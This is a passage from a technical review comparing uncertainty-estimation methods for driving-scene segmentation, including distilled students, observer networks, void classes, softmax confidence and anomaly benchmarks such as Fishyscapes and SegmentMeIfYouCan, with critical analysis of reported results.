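The simplest remedy is to change the images the student learns from. Engineers often crop, mirror or recolour training images for variety. In ordinary distillation, the target for an altered image is the teacher's prediction on the original. Englesson and Azizpour ran the teacher on the altered image itself, so the student also learned how the teacher's predictions changed. This noticeably narrowed the gap on images of house numbers. Strong alterations helped here, although they usually harm ordinary training.

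Shen and colleagues randomly changed the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue of the student's training images by up to 20%. The teacher had not trained on such images, so its runs disagreed more, as they would on new data. On CamVid, this cut the student's calibration error from 0.00463 to 0.00286 and its ranking error from 0.0219 to 0.0160. The same change did not help when they used it to train the teacher, so the benefit came from more realistic targets, not just from more varied images. Landgraf also recoloured images in the Pascal VOC experiment above, but both students still underestimated their teachers' uncertainty by about 15%.

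Distillation can also use unlabelled images, because the target comes from the teacher. Gurau and colleagues mention this as future work. It seems especially promising for driving, where test cars record far more video than anyone could annotate, including night drives and heavy rain. Training could then cover conditions that the labelled set lacks, although the student would still learn the teacher's errors.

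#### Intervals instead of averages

Other work changes the form of the target. *Regression Prior Networks* (2020) describes students that output a mixture with one component per ensemble member, which in theory preserves the full diversity of the predictions. *Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model* (2025) reports that distilling the ensemble average into a single small network does not perform well, and favours distilling the ensemble into an ensemble of smaller networks.

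Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues (2025), in *Credal Ensemble Distillation for Uncertainty Quantification*, keep a single student but teach it a range of probabilities for each class. The lower end of the range is the smallest probability that any member of the ensemble gives, and the upper end is the largest. At pixel A, the range is 0.5 to 0.9 for road and 0.1 to 0.5 for pavement. The student also needs one probability per class to choose a label. For class c with lower end l(c) and width Δ(c), this is

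p*(c) = l(c) + β Δ(c), with β = (1 − Σ l(c)) / Σ Δ(c).

The factor β moves each class's probability the same fraction of the way up its range, so that the probabilities add up to 1. For pixel A, β is (1 − 0.6) ÷ 0.8, or 0.5, which gives 0.7 for road and 0.3 for pavement.

With K classes, the student has 2K + 1 outputs: a probability and a width for each class, and β. Its loss for one image is

L = −Σ p*(c) log p*ₛ(c) + Σ (Δ(c) − Δₛ(c))² + (β − βₛ)²,

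where the subscript s marks the student's outputs. The epistemic uncertainty is the difference between the highest and the lowest entropy of any distribution that fits inside the ranges. At pixel A, the highest is 0.69, for equal probabilities, and the lowest is 0.33, for 90% road, so the uncertainty is 0.37. At pixel B, every range has zero width and the uncertainty is zero.

Wang and colleagues argue that this avoids a weakness of the Dirichlet method, which has no true Dirichlet distributions to learn from. They tested whether a student taught by an ensemble of five networks could distinguish CIFAR-10 images from house numbers and from corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The student detected unfamiliar images at least as well as several existing distillation methods and the ensemble itself.

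The method would need some adapting for road scenes. It solves two small optimisation problems for each prediction to find the highest and lowest entropy. Wang and colleagues describe the added computation as marginal, particularly for up to ten classes, but they classify whole images, whereas a Cityscapes frame has two million pixels and 19 classes. The width of the ranges could serve as a score that needs less computation, because the student predicts it directly. However, each range depends entirely on the two most extreme networks, so one badly trained member can widen it everywhere.

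#### Segmentation and depth together

EMUFormer, the last system in Landgraf's thesis, predicts both the class of each pixel and its distance from the camera, with an uncertainty for each. It is a vision transformer, and it combines distillation from an ensemble with a loss that learns uncertainty from measured data. For a pixel with true depth d, predicted depth μ and predicted variance v, this loss, the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, is

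½ log v + (d − μ)² / (2v), up to a constant.

This loss has the same form as that of Shen and colleagues, but it uses the student's own errors, measured against the true depth. This part of the training therefore doesn't depend on whether the teacher's networks disagree. Landgraf reports state-of-the-art results on Cityscapes and on NYUv2, a dataset of indoor scenes. For both tasks, the uncertainties were comparable to or better than those of a deep ensemble, with about a tenth of the computation.

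*Uncertainty-Aware Retinal Vessel Segmentation via Ensemble Distillation* (2025) applies ensemble distillation to medical images, training one network to trace blood vessels in the eye. Its loss compares the student with each member of the ensemble and adds up the results, instead of averaging the members first.

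## The three methods compared on CamVid, with and without glare

Besnier and colleagues compared the methods on CamVid to find a safety trigger. The system should accept a label only while it can guarantee a given error rate, and otherwise start a fallback, such as handing control to a human.

The segmentation network was already old in 2021, and it was weak for its time. *Bayesian SegNet* (Kendall, Badrinarayanan and Cipolla, 2015) had added dropout sampling to SegNet to produce a map of model uncertainty alongside the labels. *Triggering Failures* (Besnier, Bursuc and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up by the same group, reported 49.6% mIoU and 81.8% pixel accuracy for this kind of network on CamVid. Each test image had an animal pasted into it, which may have lowered both figures a little, but *Efficient Uncertainty Estimation for Semantic Segmentation in Videos* (2018) had already reported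 63.7% and 90.6% for another dropout network on CamVid.

CamVid is also small. Its 701 labelled frames come from four videos and are split into 367 for training, 101 for validation and 233 for testing. Kendall and Gal mention that it covers only day and dusk. The labelled frames are one second apart, so neighbouring ones look much alike and the 233 test images contain far fewer than 233 independent scenes.

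Besnier and colleagues scored pixels by softmax confidence, by the void probability and by MC dropout with 50 or only two passes. They also tested three other scores:

- **Distillation:** the output of a student taught by MC dropout. The "self-supervised" student learns only from the teacher's predictions, and the "supervised" one also learns from the human labels.

- **Test-time augmentation:** the variation over many altered copies of the image, with changes to its geometry and colours. This needs no retraining, but with 50 copies it takes as much computation as 50 dropout passes.
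- **Observer:** the disagreement between the SegNet and a second network, which is their own proposal.

Besides recall at 95% precision and AP, they reported their own measure, "Trigger 75%", which is the percentage of test images in which the system accepts more than 75% of the pixels. Despite the name, higher is meant to be better, because the fallback would not need to start on these images.

### How the observer works

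The observer has the same architecture as the SegNet and runs beside it. It receives the camera image and the SegNet's internal activations, and it outputs its own class probabilities for every pixel. The uncertainty score is the KL divergence between the two outputs. If ŷ is the SegNet's prediction and yₒ the observer's, then

u = KL(ŷ ‖ yₒ).

The SegNet itself does not change during this training, which has four steps:

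1. Run an image through the SegNet to get ŷ.
2. Obtain a second prediction, yₐ, to compare it with.
3. Compute KL(ŷ ‖ yₐ) at each pixel. If it is at or below a threshold δ, mark the pixel as certain (c = +1). Otherwise mark it as uncertain (c = −1).
4. Adjust the observer's weights to minimise c × KL(ŷ ‖ yₒ).

The last step trains the observer to match the SegNet's prediction where a pixel is certain and to differ from it where the pixel is uncertain. Suppose the SegNet gives a pixel 90% road, 5% pavement and 5% building, while the second prediction is 30% road, 65% pavement and 5% building. The divergence between them is 0.86, so with δ at 0.5 the pixel counts as uncertain. The observer can then predict 90% building. This describes the scene poorly, but its divergence from the SegNet's prediction is 2.46, so the observer correctly flags the pixel as uncertain. A distilled student would have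 to reproduce the 30%, 65% and 5%. Besnier and colleagues argue that the observer's task is much easier, because on an uncertain pixel it can predict any class except the SegNet's.

The second prediction, yₐ, is computed differently for each kind of uncertainty. For epistemic uncertainty, yₐ is the average of 50 dropout passes over the same image. For aleatoric uncertainty, ŷ is the prediction for the image with artificial glare added, and yₐ is the prediction for the clean image. A pixel counts as uncertain if the glare changes its prediction by more than δ. The total loss is the sum of the epistemic and aleatoric parts.

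Neither source needs human labels, so Besnier and colleagues call this observer self-supervised. They also trained a version that uses the true labels as yₐ, to measure how much the lack of annotation reduces performance.

The loss on uncertain pixels has no lower limit, because the divergence keeps growing as the observer's probability for the SegNet's class approaches zero. The size of the score therefore means little by itself, and an engineer has to choose the operating threshold from data.

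The observer roughly doubles the computation of a single pass. *Triggering Failures* lists this as a weakness, but its tests suggest that a much lighter observer would do worse. On the images with pasted animals, removing the observer's links to the SegNet's internal activations cut AUROC from 89.1 to 74.4. Removing the camera image cut it only to 88.2, so most of the useful information came from those activations.

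### Results on clean images

| Method | Recall at 95% precision | AP | Trigger 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout, 50 passes | 88.2 | 97.9 | 81.5 |
| MC dropout, 2 passes | 85.9 | 97.5 | 76.4 |
| Softmax confidence | 81.0 | 96.5 | 67.4 |
| Void class | 64.1 | 95.2 | 39.9 |
| Distillation, supervised | 65.9 | 95.3 | 31.8 |
| Distillation, self-supervised | 68.6 | 96.0 | 34.3 |
| Observer, self-supervised | 87.3 | 97.7 | 76.8 |
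| Observer, true labels | 89.3 | 97.9 | 81.5 |

Softmax confidence, which needs no extra training, did best of the three methods. Its recall was at least 12 points higher than either student's and 17 points higher than the void class's. At the published accuracy of 81.8%, it could accept about 70% of all pixels, compared with 75% for the self-supervised observer.

The methods differ much less in AP than in recall at 95% precision. Softmax leads the self-supervised student by 12.4 points in recall but only 0.5 in AP. If the precision curve is nearly flat where it crosses 95%, a small change in its height can change the recall a lot. The ranking of the void class and the students also depends on the measure. Both students have higher recall, but the void class has the better Trigger 75%.

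The observer's advantage is also smaller over a baseline that uses the same amount of computation. Two dropout passes reached a recall of 85.9, compared with 87.3 for the self-supervised observer. Their Trigger 75% values, 76.4 and 76.8, differ by one image out of 233. Besnier and colleagues did not report repeated training runs, so chance could explain a gap of this size.

#### What the "epistemic" table measures

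Besnier and colleagues present these figures as an evaluation of epistemic uncertainty, but the figures almost certainly measure error detection on ordinary test images. The only unknown object in their paper is an animal in an illustration. The supplement to *Triggering Failures* gives the same AP values, 96.5 for softmax confidence and 97.9 for MC dropout, in a table of error detection on CamVid. On the images with pasted animals, the two methods score 94.9 and 97.3. The ranking above therefore applies to mislabelled kerbs and fences, and is weak evidence of how the methods would rank on unknown objects, such as a deer on the road.

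The void class did better in this test than expected from the truck-or-bus argument in Section 3. One likely reason is that its training pixels include patches too distant or hidden to identify, so the void probability may rise wherever the view is poor.

The void class's result is also unstable. In the supplement, its AP is 90.7 on what appears to be the same task, 4.5 points lower than in the first paper. The highest and lowest AP in the table above differ by 2.7 points, so how the group trained the void network evidently mattered more than most of the differences between methods.

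MC dropout's lead over softmax confidence is uncertain for a similar reason. In the supplement, softmax confidence has an AUROC of 84.4, the same as Corbière found with a SegNet on CamVid, but MC dropout has 88.5 instead of Corbière's 84.6. The benefit of MC dropout's extra computation seems to depend on details of the dropout network.

### Results with artificial glare

Detecting a blinded camera is a practical problem. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, told Tesla in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) that it had upgraded an investigation into whether the company's driving software fails to detect reduced visibility and alert the driver in time. NHTSA counted nine incidents, one of them fatal.

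Besnier and colleagues simulated glare by greatly increasing the brightness inside an ellipse of random size and position. They trained the students and the observers on images with either this glare or random patches, and tested every method on glare. The other methods had no training on either.

| Method | Noise in training | Recall at 95% precision | AP | Trigger 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout, 50 passes | none | 0.1 | 83.9 | 18.9 |
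| MC dropout, 2 passes | none | 0.0 | 83.7 | 15.5 |
| Softmax confidence | none | 1.0 | 90.5 | 17.2 |
| Void class | none | 0.3 | 82.7 | 8.2 |
| Test-time augmentation, 50 passes | none | 44.7 | 91.7 | 14.3 |
| Distillation, supervised | glare | 0.0 | 83.3 | 2.2 |
| Distillation, supervised | patches | 0.3 | 85.7 | 4.1 |
| Distillation, self-supervised | glare | 1.6 | 84.1 | 3.0 |
| Distillation, self-supervised | patches | 1.9 | 85.5 | 4.3 |
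| Observer, self-supervised | glare | 68.4 | 95.3 | 23.2 |
| Observer, true labels | glare | 79.4 | 96.6 | 39.2 |
| Observer, self-supervised | patches | 46.7 | 92.3 | 15.1 |
| Observer, true labels | patches | 54.5 | 93.8 | 26.2 |

#### Softmax confidence: a recall of 1 and an AP of 90

The recall of softmax confidence fell from 81.0 to 1.0, yet its AP is still 90.5. Both figures can be right if confident errors rank near the top. For example, if 7% of the most confident pixels are wrong, precision is 93%, so no threshold in that range meets the 95% target, but those pixels still contribute a precision of 93% to the AP.

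Softmax would have looked better with a target of 90%. Its precision is below 95% at almost every threshold, so it can average 90.5 only if precision is at least 90% over about 9% of the recall range, and probably over much more, because precision usually falls towards the end of the ranking. Softmax confidence still contained information about errors under glare, but it could not identify a group of pixels with few enough errors for a strict safety rule.

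The confident errors probably come from the bright ellipse. Sky is bright and uniform, and it is one of the easiest CamVid classes, with about 95% of its pixels labelled correctly in the 2018 video study. A network trained without glare may label a bright patch "sky" as confidently as it labels real sky.

#### Is this aleatoric uncertainty?

MC dropout did even worse than softmax confidence, with an AP of 83.9. Besnier and colleagues explain that the method is not designed to capture aleatoric uncertainty. That is only part of the explanation, because *Triggering Failures* computes the MC dropout score as the entropy of the averaged prediction, which includes aleatoric uncertainty. The score would therefore have risen if the individual runs had given uncertain predictions for the glare. Most runs probably gave the same wrong label with high confidence instead.

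The uncertainty under glare is partly epistemic, because the training data did not show what glare looks like. *Extracting Uncertainty Estimates from Mixtures of Experts for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) states that softmax entropy can capture aleatoric uncertainty for inputs similar to the training data. The artificial glare was unlike the training data, so the test mixes aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

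Test-time augmentation does not require training on images with glare. Changing the colours or geometry of the image probably affects the false "sky" label more than it affects a label based on real detail, which would explain the recall of 44.7. However, the method requires many passes, and on clean images its AP in the supplement is 96.3, slightly below the 96.5 of softmax confidence.

#### Why the distilled students failed

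The students did train on noisy images, but when a student received an image with glare, its target was the teacher's prediction on the *clean* image. If the ellipse of glare covered a stretch of road that the teacher had labelled with 98% confidence, the student's target there was still "road" with 98% confidence. This probably taught the students to give high confidence even where glare hid the scene, although Besnier and colleagues don't draw this conclusion.

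With unlimited data, such training need not cause overconfidence. The glare would hide road in some images and buildings in others, and a student that could not distinguish them would minimise its loss by spreading its probability over both. With only 367 training images, however, a student can learn to identify each scene from the visible part and memorise what lies behind the ellipse, which does not help on a new street.

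The results give this explanation some support. Both students had a slightly lower AP when they trained on the glare used in the test than when they trained on patches, whereas training on that glare helped the observers considerably.

The observer learned from the same pairs of glared and clean images, but it was trained to signal uncertainty wherever the two predictions differed greatly. It therefore learned where glare had changed the predicted label, rather than how to restore it.

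#### How far the observer's win extends

A recall of 68.4, or 79.4 with true labels, is a large improvement, but the comparison favours the observer. The observer was trained on glare from the same generator as the test images, while the SegNet behind the softmax score was trained without glare. Besnier and colleagues did not retrain the SegNet with glare, train the void class to flag it, or train for high entropy on it. They also did not try a simple detector of overexposed pixels, which might do well on an extremely bright ellipse.

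Training on patches and testing on glare is the fairer comparison. The self-supervised observer's recall fell to 46.7, two points above test-time augmentation, and its AP was only 0.6 higher. Besnier and colleagues say the observer outperforms the alternatives "by a large margin", which is true for softmax confidence, MC dropout and distillation but not for test-time augmentation. The observer's main advantage over test-time augmentation is that it needs about a twenty-fifth of the computation.

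The Trigger 75% column is hard to interpret under glare. At the threshold where MC dropout has a recall of 0.1%, the system accepts about 0.1% of all pixels, so practically no image could have more than 75% of its pixels accepted, but the table gives 18.9%. The column must use a different threshold, perhaps one chosen for each image or carried over from clean images. If it was carried over, a high value could mean that the system accepts too many pixels in images with glare.

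#### A later test with lens flare

The 2024 BRAVO challenge tested segmentation networks on a wider range of conditions. One of its six image sets has 308 Cityscapes images with random light flares (*First Place Solution to the ECCV 2024 BRAVO Challenge*, 2024). The others include real bad weather and synthetic raindrops. In *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024*, the organisers, Vu, Valle and colleagues (2024), used the later version of the observer on a newer segmentation network as a baseline.

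Averaged over the five sets with scored labels, the observer had an AUROC of 87.8 for telling correct pixels from wrong ones, compared with 77.2 for the confidence of SegFormer, a standard transformer network. Softmax confidence from a large DINOv2 network with a simple linear output layer reached 92.3 without a second network. A much smaller transformer with an mIoU of only 44.9% still reached 89.2 with softmax confidence, so a high score doesn't depend on accurate labels alone. These results come from different networks, so they don't isolate the value of the observer, but they show that its lead over softmax confidence on the old SegNet doesn't carry over to every newer network.

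They also provide little evidence about the centre of a flare. Vu and colleagues excluded the pixels under the brightest part from this score because nobody could label them from the image. Besnier and colleagues don't mention doing this, so their test probably counts many pixels where the scene is invisible, and an observer can raise its score a lot there by flagging the ellipse.

### Why Holder and Shafique reached a different result

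On CamVid, distillation did worse than softmax confidence even on clean images. On Cityscapes, however, Holder and Shafique found their student model's uncertainty "significantly more meaningful" than softmax probability. The two studies' distillation methods were rather different.

The students differ most in their training targets. Besnier and colleagues took their method from Gurau and colleagues, whose student they describe as learning the variance produced by dropout, but that student's loss contains only the mean. Holder and Shafique's student also learns the spread, through a separate output. The CamVid student has one output for both the label and the uncertainty, and Besnier and colleagues blame its performance on the difficulty of learning the two together.

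Their observer's results strengthen this explanation. The observer is also a kind of distillation, since it learns from the same 50 dropout passes, but it copies only the "certain" or "uncertain" output, while the SegNet does the labelling. On clean images its recall was 87.3, compared with 68.6 for the self-supervised student and 88.2 for the teacher, so the information could be learned. Part of the gain may come from the observer's access to the SegNet's activations, which the student lacked.

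Small experiments also show that a student can preserve its teacher's uncertainty. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) compared the entropy of teachers and students on simple datasets, such as handwritten digits and wines. For both logistic regression and a small neural network, the student's entropy stayed close to the teacher's on correctly and incorrectly classified examples. The test examples resembled the training data, and a teacher's entropy is much easier to copy on such examples than on street images with glare.

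The teachers also differ, since the CamVid teacher is a single dropout network, while Holder and Shafique's ensemble of 25 deliberately varied networks gives the student more disagreement to learn from. Their student did not copy all of that disagreement. Landgraf and colleagues calculated that the student's mean uncertainty was within 0.01 of the teacher's in only five of the 19 classes.

The conflict may come as much from the measures as from the methods. Softmax confidence can rank pixels well even if its values for wrong pixels are evenly spread, which looks bad in the histograms that Holder and Shafique relied on. For example, a network might label 95% of pixels correctly and give a confidence above 0.9 to 90% of the correct pixels and 12% of the wrong ones. Accepting everything above 0.9 would then keep 85.5% of all pixels as correct labels and 0.6% as errors, a precision of 99.3%.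 The histograms show correct and wrong pixels on separate scales, which hides how rare the errors are.

Recall at 95% precision would have been just as unhelpful on Cityscapes, because the student and softmax confidence would both have scored 100%.

The two studies disagree less on degraded images. Holder and Shafique observed that their student's overall uncertainty rose in fog and rain, but its uncertainty maps matched the actual errors less well than on clear images. A student's uncertainty can therefore rise on an unusual image and still fail to mark the misclassified pixels. Recall at 95% precision tests how well it marks those pixels.

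Neither study trained both kinds of student from one teacher. Shen and colleagues did so on CamVid, where the student trained to match the teacher's whole distribution beat the one trained to match only its mean. This suggests that the choice of training target is the main explanation. However, they did not compare either student with softmax confidence, so it is unknown whether the better student would also have beaten it on CamVid.

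## Detecting objects the network was never taught

The CamVid comparison measured how well each score detects ordinary errors. To learn which score would detect a deer on the road, researchers need test images with unknown objects and a way to stop competitors from training on those objects. Two public benchmarks, Fishyscapes and SegmentMeIfYouCan, meet both needs for networks trained on Cityscapes.

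### Fishyscapes

Blum and colleagues keep most of their test images secret. Teams submit programs, and the organisers run them on those images.

The Static part has 1,000 hidden Cityscapes images with objects from Pascal VOC pasted in, such as sheep, sofas and aeroplanes. Blum and colleagues added synthetic fog to some of the images so that a program cannot find the object by comparing the image with the Cityscapes original. The Web part works the same way but takes new objects from the internet every three months.

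The Lost & Found part has 275 hidden photographs of real objects on real roads. They come from an older dataset, LostAndFound, which used the same camera setup as Cityscapes. The original labels covered only the road and the objects, so Blum and colleagues labelled the rest of each scene. They also removed the sequences in which the hazard was a child or a bicycle, because Cityscapes contains both.

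| Score | Lost & Found AP | Lost & Found FPR95 | Static AP | Static FPR95 | mIoU on Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.3 | 95.0 | 2.5 | 95.0 | – |
| Maximum softmax probability | 1.8 | 44.8 | 12.9 | 39.8 | 80.3 |
| Void class | 10.3 | 22.1 | 45.0 | 19.4 | 70.4 |
| MC dropout, mutual information | 9.8 | 38.5 | 48.7 | 15.5 | 73.8 |
| Dirichlet network | 34.3 | 47.4 | 31.3 | 84.6 | 70.5 |
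| Feature density | 4.3 | 47.2 | 62.1 | 17.4 | 80.3 |

On the real photographs, the void class has almost six times the AP of softmax confidence, but neither is usable. Unknown objects fill only 0.3% of the scored pixels. At the threshold that catches 95% of those pixels, the void class flags about 77 harmless pixels for every object pixel it catches, and softmax confidence flags about 157. The last column shows the ten-point drop in mIoU from Section 3.

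The Dirichlet network got the best AP on real photographs. Blum and colleagues trained it to output a flat distribution on the same void pixels used to train the void class, so those pixels contain more useful information than the void class captures. But the Dirichlet network's FPR95 is poor, because it gave some unknown pixels lower uncertainty scores than a large share of the normal ones.

The feature-density method learns which internal features are common in the training images and flags rare ones. It did best on pasted objects until Blum and colleagues improved the pasting between March and June 2019 by adding motion blur and matching the objects' colours to the scene. Its AP on Web objects then fell from 78.9 to 41.9, while the AP of softmax confidence hardly changed (17.7 to 17.8) and that of the void class rose from 52.9 to 56.8. A high score on pasted objects can therefore depend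 heavily on how they were pasted.

### SegmentMeIfYouCan

Chan and colleagues wanted more variety than Fishyscapes Lost & Found, whose public part, by their count, shows seven kinds of object in twelve scenes. Their benchmark uses only real images. The images are public but the labels are not, so teams submit their scores for evaluation.

The anomaly track has 100 images from the web, each of a different scene, with 26 kinds of unknown object. An object counts as unknown if it fits none of the 19 Cityscapes classes, and it can be anywhere in the image. The obstacle track has 327 images and scores only the road ahead. Anything on the road counts as an obstacle, whether or not the network was trained on its class, so there is no need to decide whether a van belongs to the car class. In practice, Chan and colleagues chose obstacles that are also unknown, such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree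 stumps.

They also count whole objects. For a real object k, let P be all the flagged regions that touch it, and let A be the pixels of other real objects. The overlap is

sIoU(k) = |k ∩ P| / |(k ∪ P) \ A|.

Removing A means that one flagged region covering two neighbouring sheep doesn't count against the detector. An object is found if its overlap exceeds a threshold, and a flagged region is a false alarm if too little of it lies on real objects. The F1 score combines the counts:

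F1 = 2 × found / (2 × found + missed + false alarms)

The table compares softmax confidence with the void class on both tracks and on two versions of the older photographs.

| Test | Chance AP | Softmax AP | Void AP | Softmax FPR95 | Void FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly track | 14 | 28.0 | 36.8 | 72.0 | 63.5 |
| Obstacle track | 0.3 | 15.7 | 9.2 | 16.6 | 41.5 |
| LostAndFound, road only | 0.8 | 30.1 | 4.4 | 33.2 | 47.0 |
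| Fishyscapes Lost & Found, public images | 0.3 | 5.6 | 11.7 | 40.5 | 15.3 |

(The UNO paper gives slightly different void scores for the two tracks, 36.6 and 10.4, which Section 3 quotes.)

Both methods are far from useful when scored by object. With an overlap threshold of 25%, softmax confidence misses 255 of the 388 obstacles and raises 1,494 false alarms. The void class raises only 350 false alarms, but it misses 350 obstacles. Even these figures overstate how well the methods would work in a car, because the benchmark sets each method's pixel threshold using the true labels, which a car would not have.

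### Why the void class wins here and loses on CamVid

The void class beats softmax confidence on Fishyscapes and the anomaly track, although softmax confidence was clearly better on CamVid. Most of this reversal comes from the difference in task, since the CamVid test covered ordinary errors, about which the void score contains little information (Section 3).

FPR95 shows the change most clearly because it doesn't depend on how common the positives are. In the supplement to *Triggering Failures*, Besnier and colleagues report that, to catch 95% of ordinary errors on CamVid, softmax confidence flags 61.9% of the correct pixels and the void class flags 79.9%. To catch 95% of the object pixels in Fishyscapes Lost & Found, softmax confidence flags 44.8% of the normal pixels and the void class flags 22.1%. The void class is therefore 18 points worse than softmax confidence at detecting errors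 but about 23 points better at detecting unknown objects, although the two comparisons use different networks and images.

In the error-detection test of Blum and colleagues, softmax confidence had an AP of 67.4, against 38.9 for a random score, which confirms that it contains real information about mistakes. They give no void score for that test, for the reason in Section 3. Softmax confidence had an AP of only 1.8 on Lost & Found, but much of the difference arises because errors made up 39% of the pixels in the first test and unknown objects only 0.3% in the second. The two scores therefore don't show that softmax confidence works for errors and fails completely on unknown objects. By FPR95, softmax confidence is mediocre at both tasks, while the void class is poor at one and better at the other.

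Softmax confidence comes out ahead on the obstacle track even though the objects there are also unknown, so the difference between the tasks does not explain that result. The two versions of the LostAndFound photographs suggest that the area being scored also matters. The void class has twice the AP of softmax confidence when the whole scene is scored, but only a seventh of it when scoring is limited to the road.

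Softmax confidence raises many of its false alarms on outlines and distant clutter. Most of these lie off the road, so scoring only the road removes most of them. This helps softmax confidence, but the void class's AP falls. The reason may be that some of the road surfaces are unfamiliar. Blum and colleagues saw the void class raise false alarms in LostAndFound's unfamiliar car parks and side streets, and the obstacle track includes snow, dirt and surfaces that Cityscapes lacks. The two versions of LostAndFound also use different selections of images, so this comparison is only suggestive.

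If a car already has the road's location, the void class may therefore be the worse of the two options, even for detecting unknown objects.

### The observer, trained on artificial failures

*Triggering Failures* introduced a new way to train the observer network from Section 5. The new observer learns from human labels to estimate the probability that the segmentation network's label is wrong. A good segmentation network makes few mistakes on its training images, which leaves the observer little to learn from, so Besnier and colleagues deliberately caused more mistakes.

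They did this with adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image that make a network fail. For an image x, the altered image is

x̃ = x + ε × sign(∇L) × Ω.

Here ∇L is the gradient of the segmentation loss with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction in which changing each pixel increases the loss most. The step size ε is small (0.02 on CamVid). The mask Ω is 1 inside a randomly shaped patch and 0 elsewhere, so the attack covers an object-like area. The segmentation network stays fixed, and the observer learns to flag the patch. On CamVid images with pasted animals, this training cut the observer's FPR95 from 54.2% to 44.6%, whereas attacking the whole image cut it only to 51.9%. Training the segmentation network itself on attacked images lowered its mIoU from 49.6% to 41.6%, which supports keeping that network fixed.

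The tests used the CamVid images with animals and two other datasets. StreetHazards has simulated images from six virtual towns, with 250 kinds of odd object. BDD-Anomaly has real images and leaves motorcycles and trains out of its training set. The table gives AUROC.

| Score | CamVid with animals | StreetHazards | BDD-Anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 83.2 | 80.8 | 80.1 |
| Void class | 80.2 | 73.5 | 75.3 |
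| Deep ensemble, 3 networks | 87.7 | 88.9 | 82.3 |
| MC dropout, 50 passes | 90.1 | 92.2 | 82.6 |
| Observer | 90.9 | 92.7 | 82.8 |

The void class does worse than softmax confidence on all three tests. These tests almost certainly count ordinary errors along with the unknown objects, so the result doesn't necessarily contradict Fishyscapes. In a closely related version of BDD-Anomaly, unknown objects fill only about 1% of the scored pixels. The positives in this table are the pixels to be trusted, so if only unknown objects counted as uncertain, a random score would have an AP of about 99. The best method, the observer, has 96.2. The figures make sense only if chance is near 87, the network's pixel accuracy on that dataset, which means every mislabelled pixel counts as uncertain.

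The void class comes closer to softmax confidence when animals are present. On clean CamVid images, its AUROC was 67.3 against 84.4 for softmax confidence, a gap of 17 points. With animals, its AUROC rises to 80.2 and the gap shrinks to 3 points. The animals alone may not account for this rise. Even if the void class assigned higher uncertainty to every animal pixel than to any correctly classified pixel, animals would have to make up about 40% of all misclassified pixels to produce it. Differences in how the group trained its void networks may explain some of the rise.

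The observer outperforms softmax confidence by a large margin on the first two datasets and a small one on the third. With DeepLabv3+, a newer segmentation network, the margin on BDD-Anomaly was even smaller, at 83.0 to 81.4.

#### Where is distillation?

Neither the original Fishyscapes results nor those of SegmentMeIfYouCan include a student distilled from MC dropout or an ensemble, so distillation can't be ranked here. The scores of possible teachers give a rough idea of how a student would perform. On the obstacle track, MC dropout has an AP of 3.7 and the ensemble 1.1, compared with 15.7 for softmax confidence, so a student that copied either teacher perfectly would detect obstacles poorly. The dropout network on Fishyscapes would be a more promising teacher, with an AP of 9.8 on real objects.

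### Detectors trained with negatives

The best detectors of 2026 perform much better than the simple baselines. *LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026) lists recent results on the hidden SegmentMeIfYouCan labels. The table compares some of them with the 2021 results of Chan and colleagues.

| Detector | What it needs besides ordinary training | Anomaly AP | Anomaly FPR95 | Obstacle AP | Obstacle FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
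| Softmax confidence | nothing | 28.0 | 72.0 | 15.7 | 16.6 |
| Void class | void pixels | 36.8 | 63.5 | 9.2 | 41.5 |
| High-entropy training | COCO images | 85.5 | 15.0 | 85.1 | 0.8 |
| RbA | mask-based network, synthetic negatives | 90.9 | 11.6 | 91.8 | 0.5 |
| UNO | mask-based network, negatives | 96.3 | 2.0 | 93.2 | 0.2 |
| MultiShiftSeg | images altered by a generative model | 91.9 | 4.9 | 95.3 | 0.07 |
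| LARAD | DINOv2, synthetic anomalies | 96.6 | 2.5 | 90.6 | 0.07 |

The largest improvement came early, from training on COCO images. Mask-based networks such as RbA, by Nayal and colleagues, added several more points, and the leading methods now differ little. On the obstacle track, a method with an FPR95 of 0.07% wrongly flags about one pixel for every four obstacle pixels it catches, while softmax confidence wrongly flags 57 pixels for every obstacle pixel it catches.

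Small differences between the top-ranked methods deserve little weight. The anomaly track has used the same 100 images since 2021, and Chan and colleagues warned from the start that methods could overfit to the benchmark even though its labels are hidden. They also said that a good score does not mean a system is ready for real roads.

#### Familiar objects in the wrong place

Mu and colleagues object that most training negatives teach a network to detect strange textures. A traffic cone or rubbish bin looks normal in a street but is dangerous in the middle of a lane. They therefore built 6,000 training images by moving ordinary Cityscapes objects onto the road, and removed by hand the ones that floated or had the wrong perspective.

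Their detector adds a small branch to a fixed segmentation network, and softmax confidence steers it:

1. The segmentation network produces class probabilities in the usual way.
2. The score 1 − max p(c) gives a map of suspicion.
3. The branch directs its attention to image patches where this score exceeds 0.1.
4. From those patches it predicts masks of whole unknown objects.

Softmax confidence, the score that takes the least compute in this comparison, thus serves as a first filter in one of the best detectors. The detector may also inherit its weakness, because if the segmentation network is more than 90% confident across an entire unknown object, the branch has no patch on that object to attend to. The benchmark scores also leave the main idea largely untested, because the obstacles in SegmentMeIfYouCan are unfamiliar objects as well as misplaced ones.

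LARAD does less well on small obstacles. On Fishyscapes Lost & Found its AP is 77.8, while PixOOD, which compares a pixel's features with those of the known classes, reaches 93.6 with an FPR95 of 0.54%. Mu and colleagues attribute LARAD's weaker result to the network's reliance on scene layout, which makes it less sensitive to tiny isolated objects. On the anomaly track, however, PixOOD's AP is only 68.9, with an FPR95 of 54.3%.

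#### Detectors that use language

Some detectors use models trained to match images with text. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) adds features from such a model to Mask2Anomaly, another mask-based detector, and gains 6.4 points of AP on the anomaly track. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses CLIP, a popular model of this kind. Its detector reaches 92.8 on the anomaly track, and 75.0 on Fishyscapes Lost & Found when it also receives text prompts for unknown objects.

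### Detectors that need no negatives

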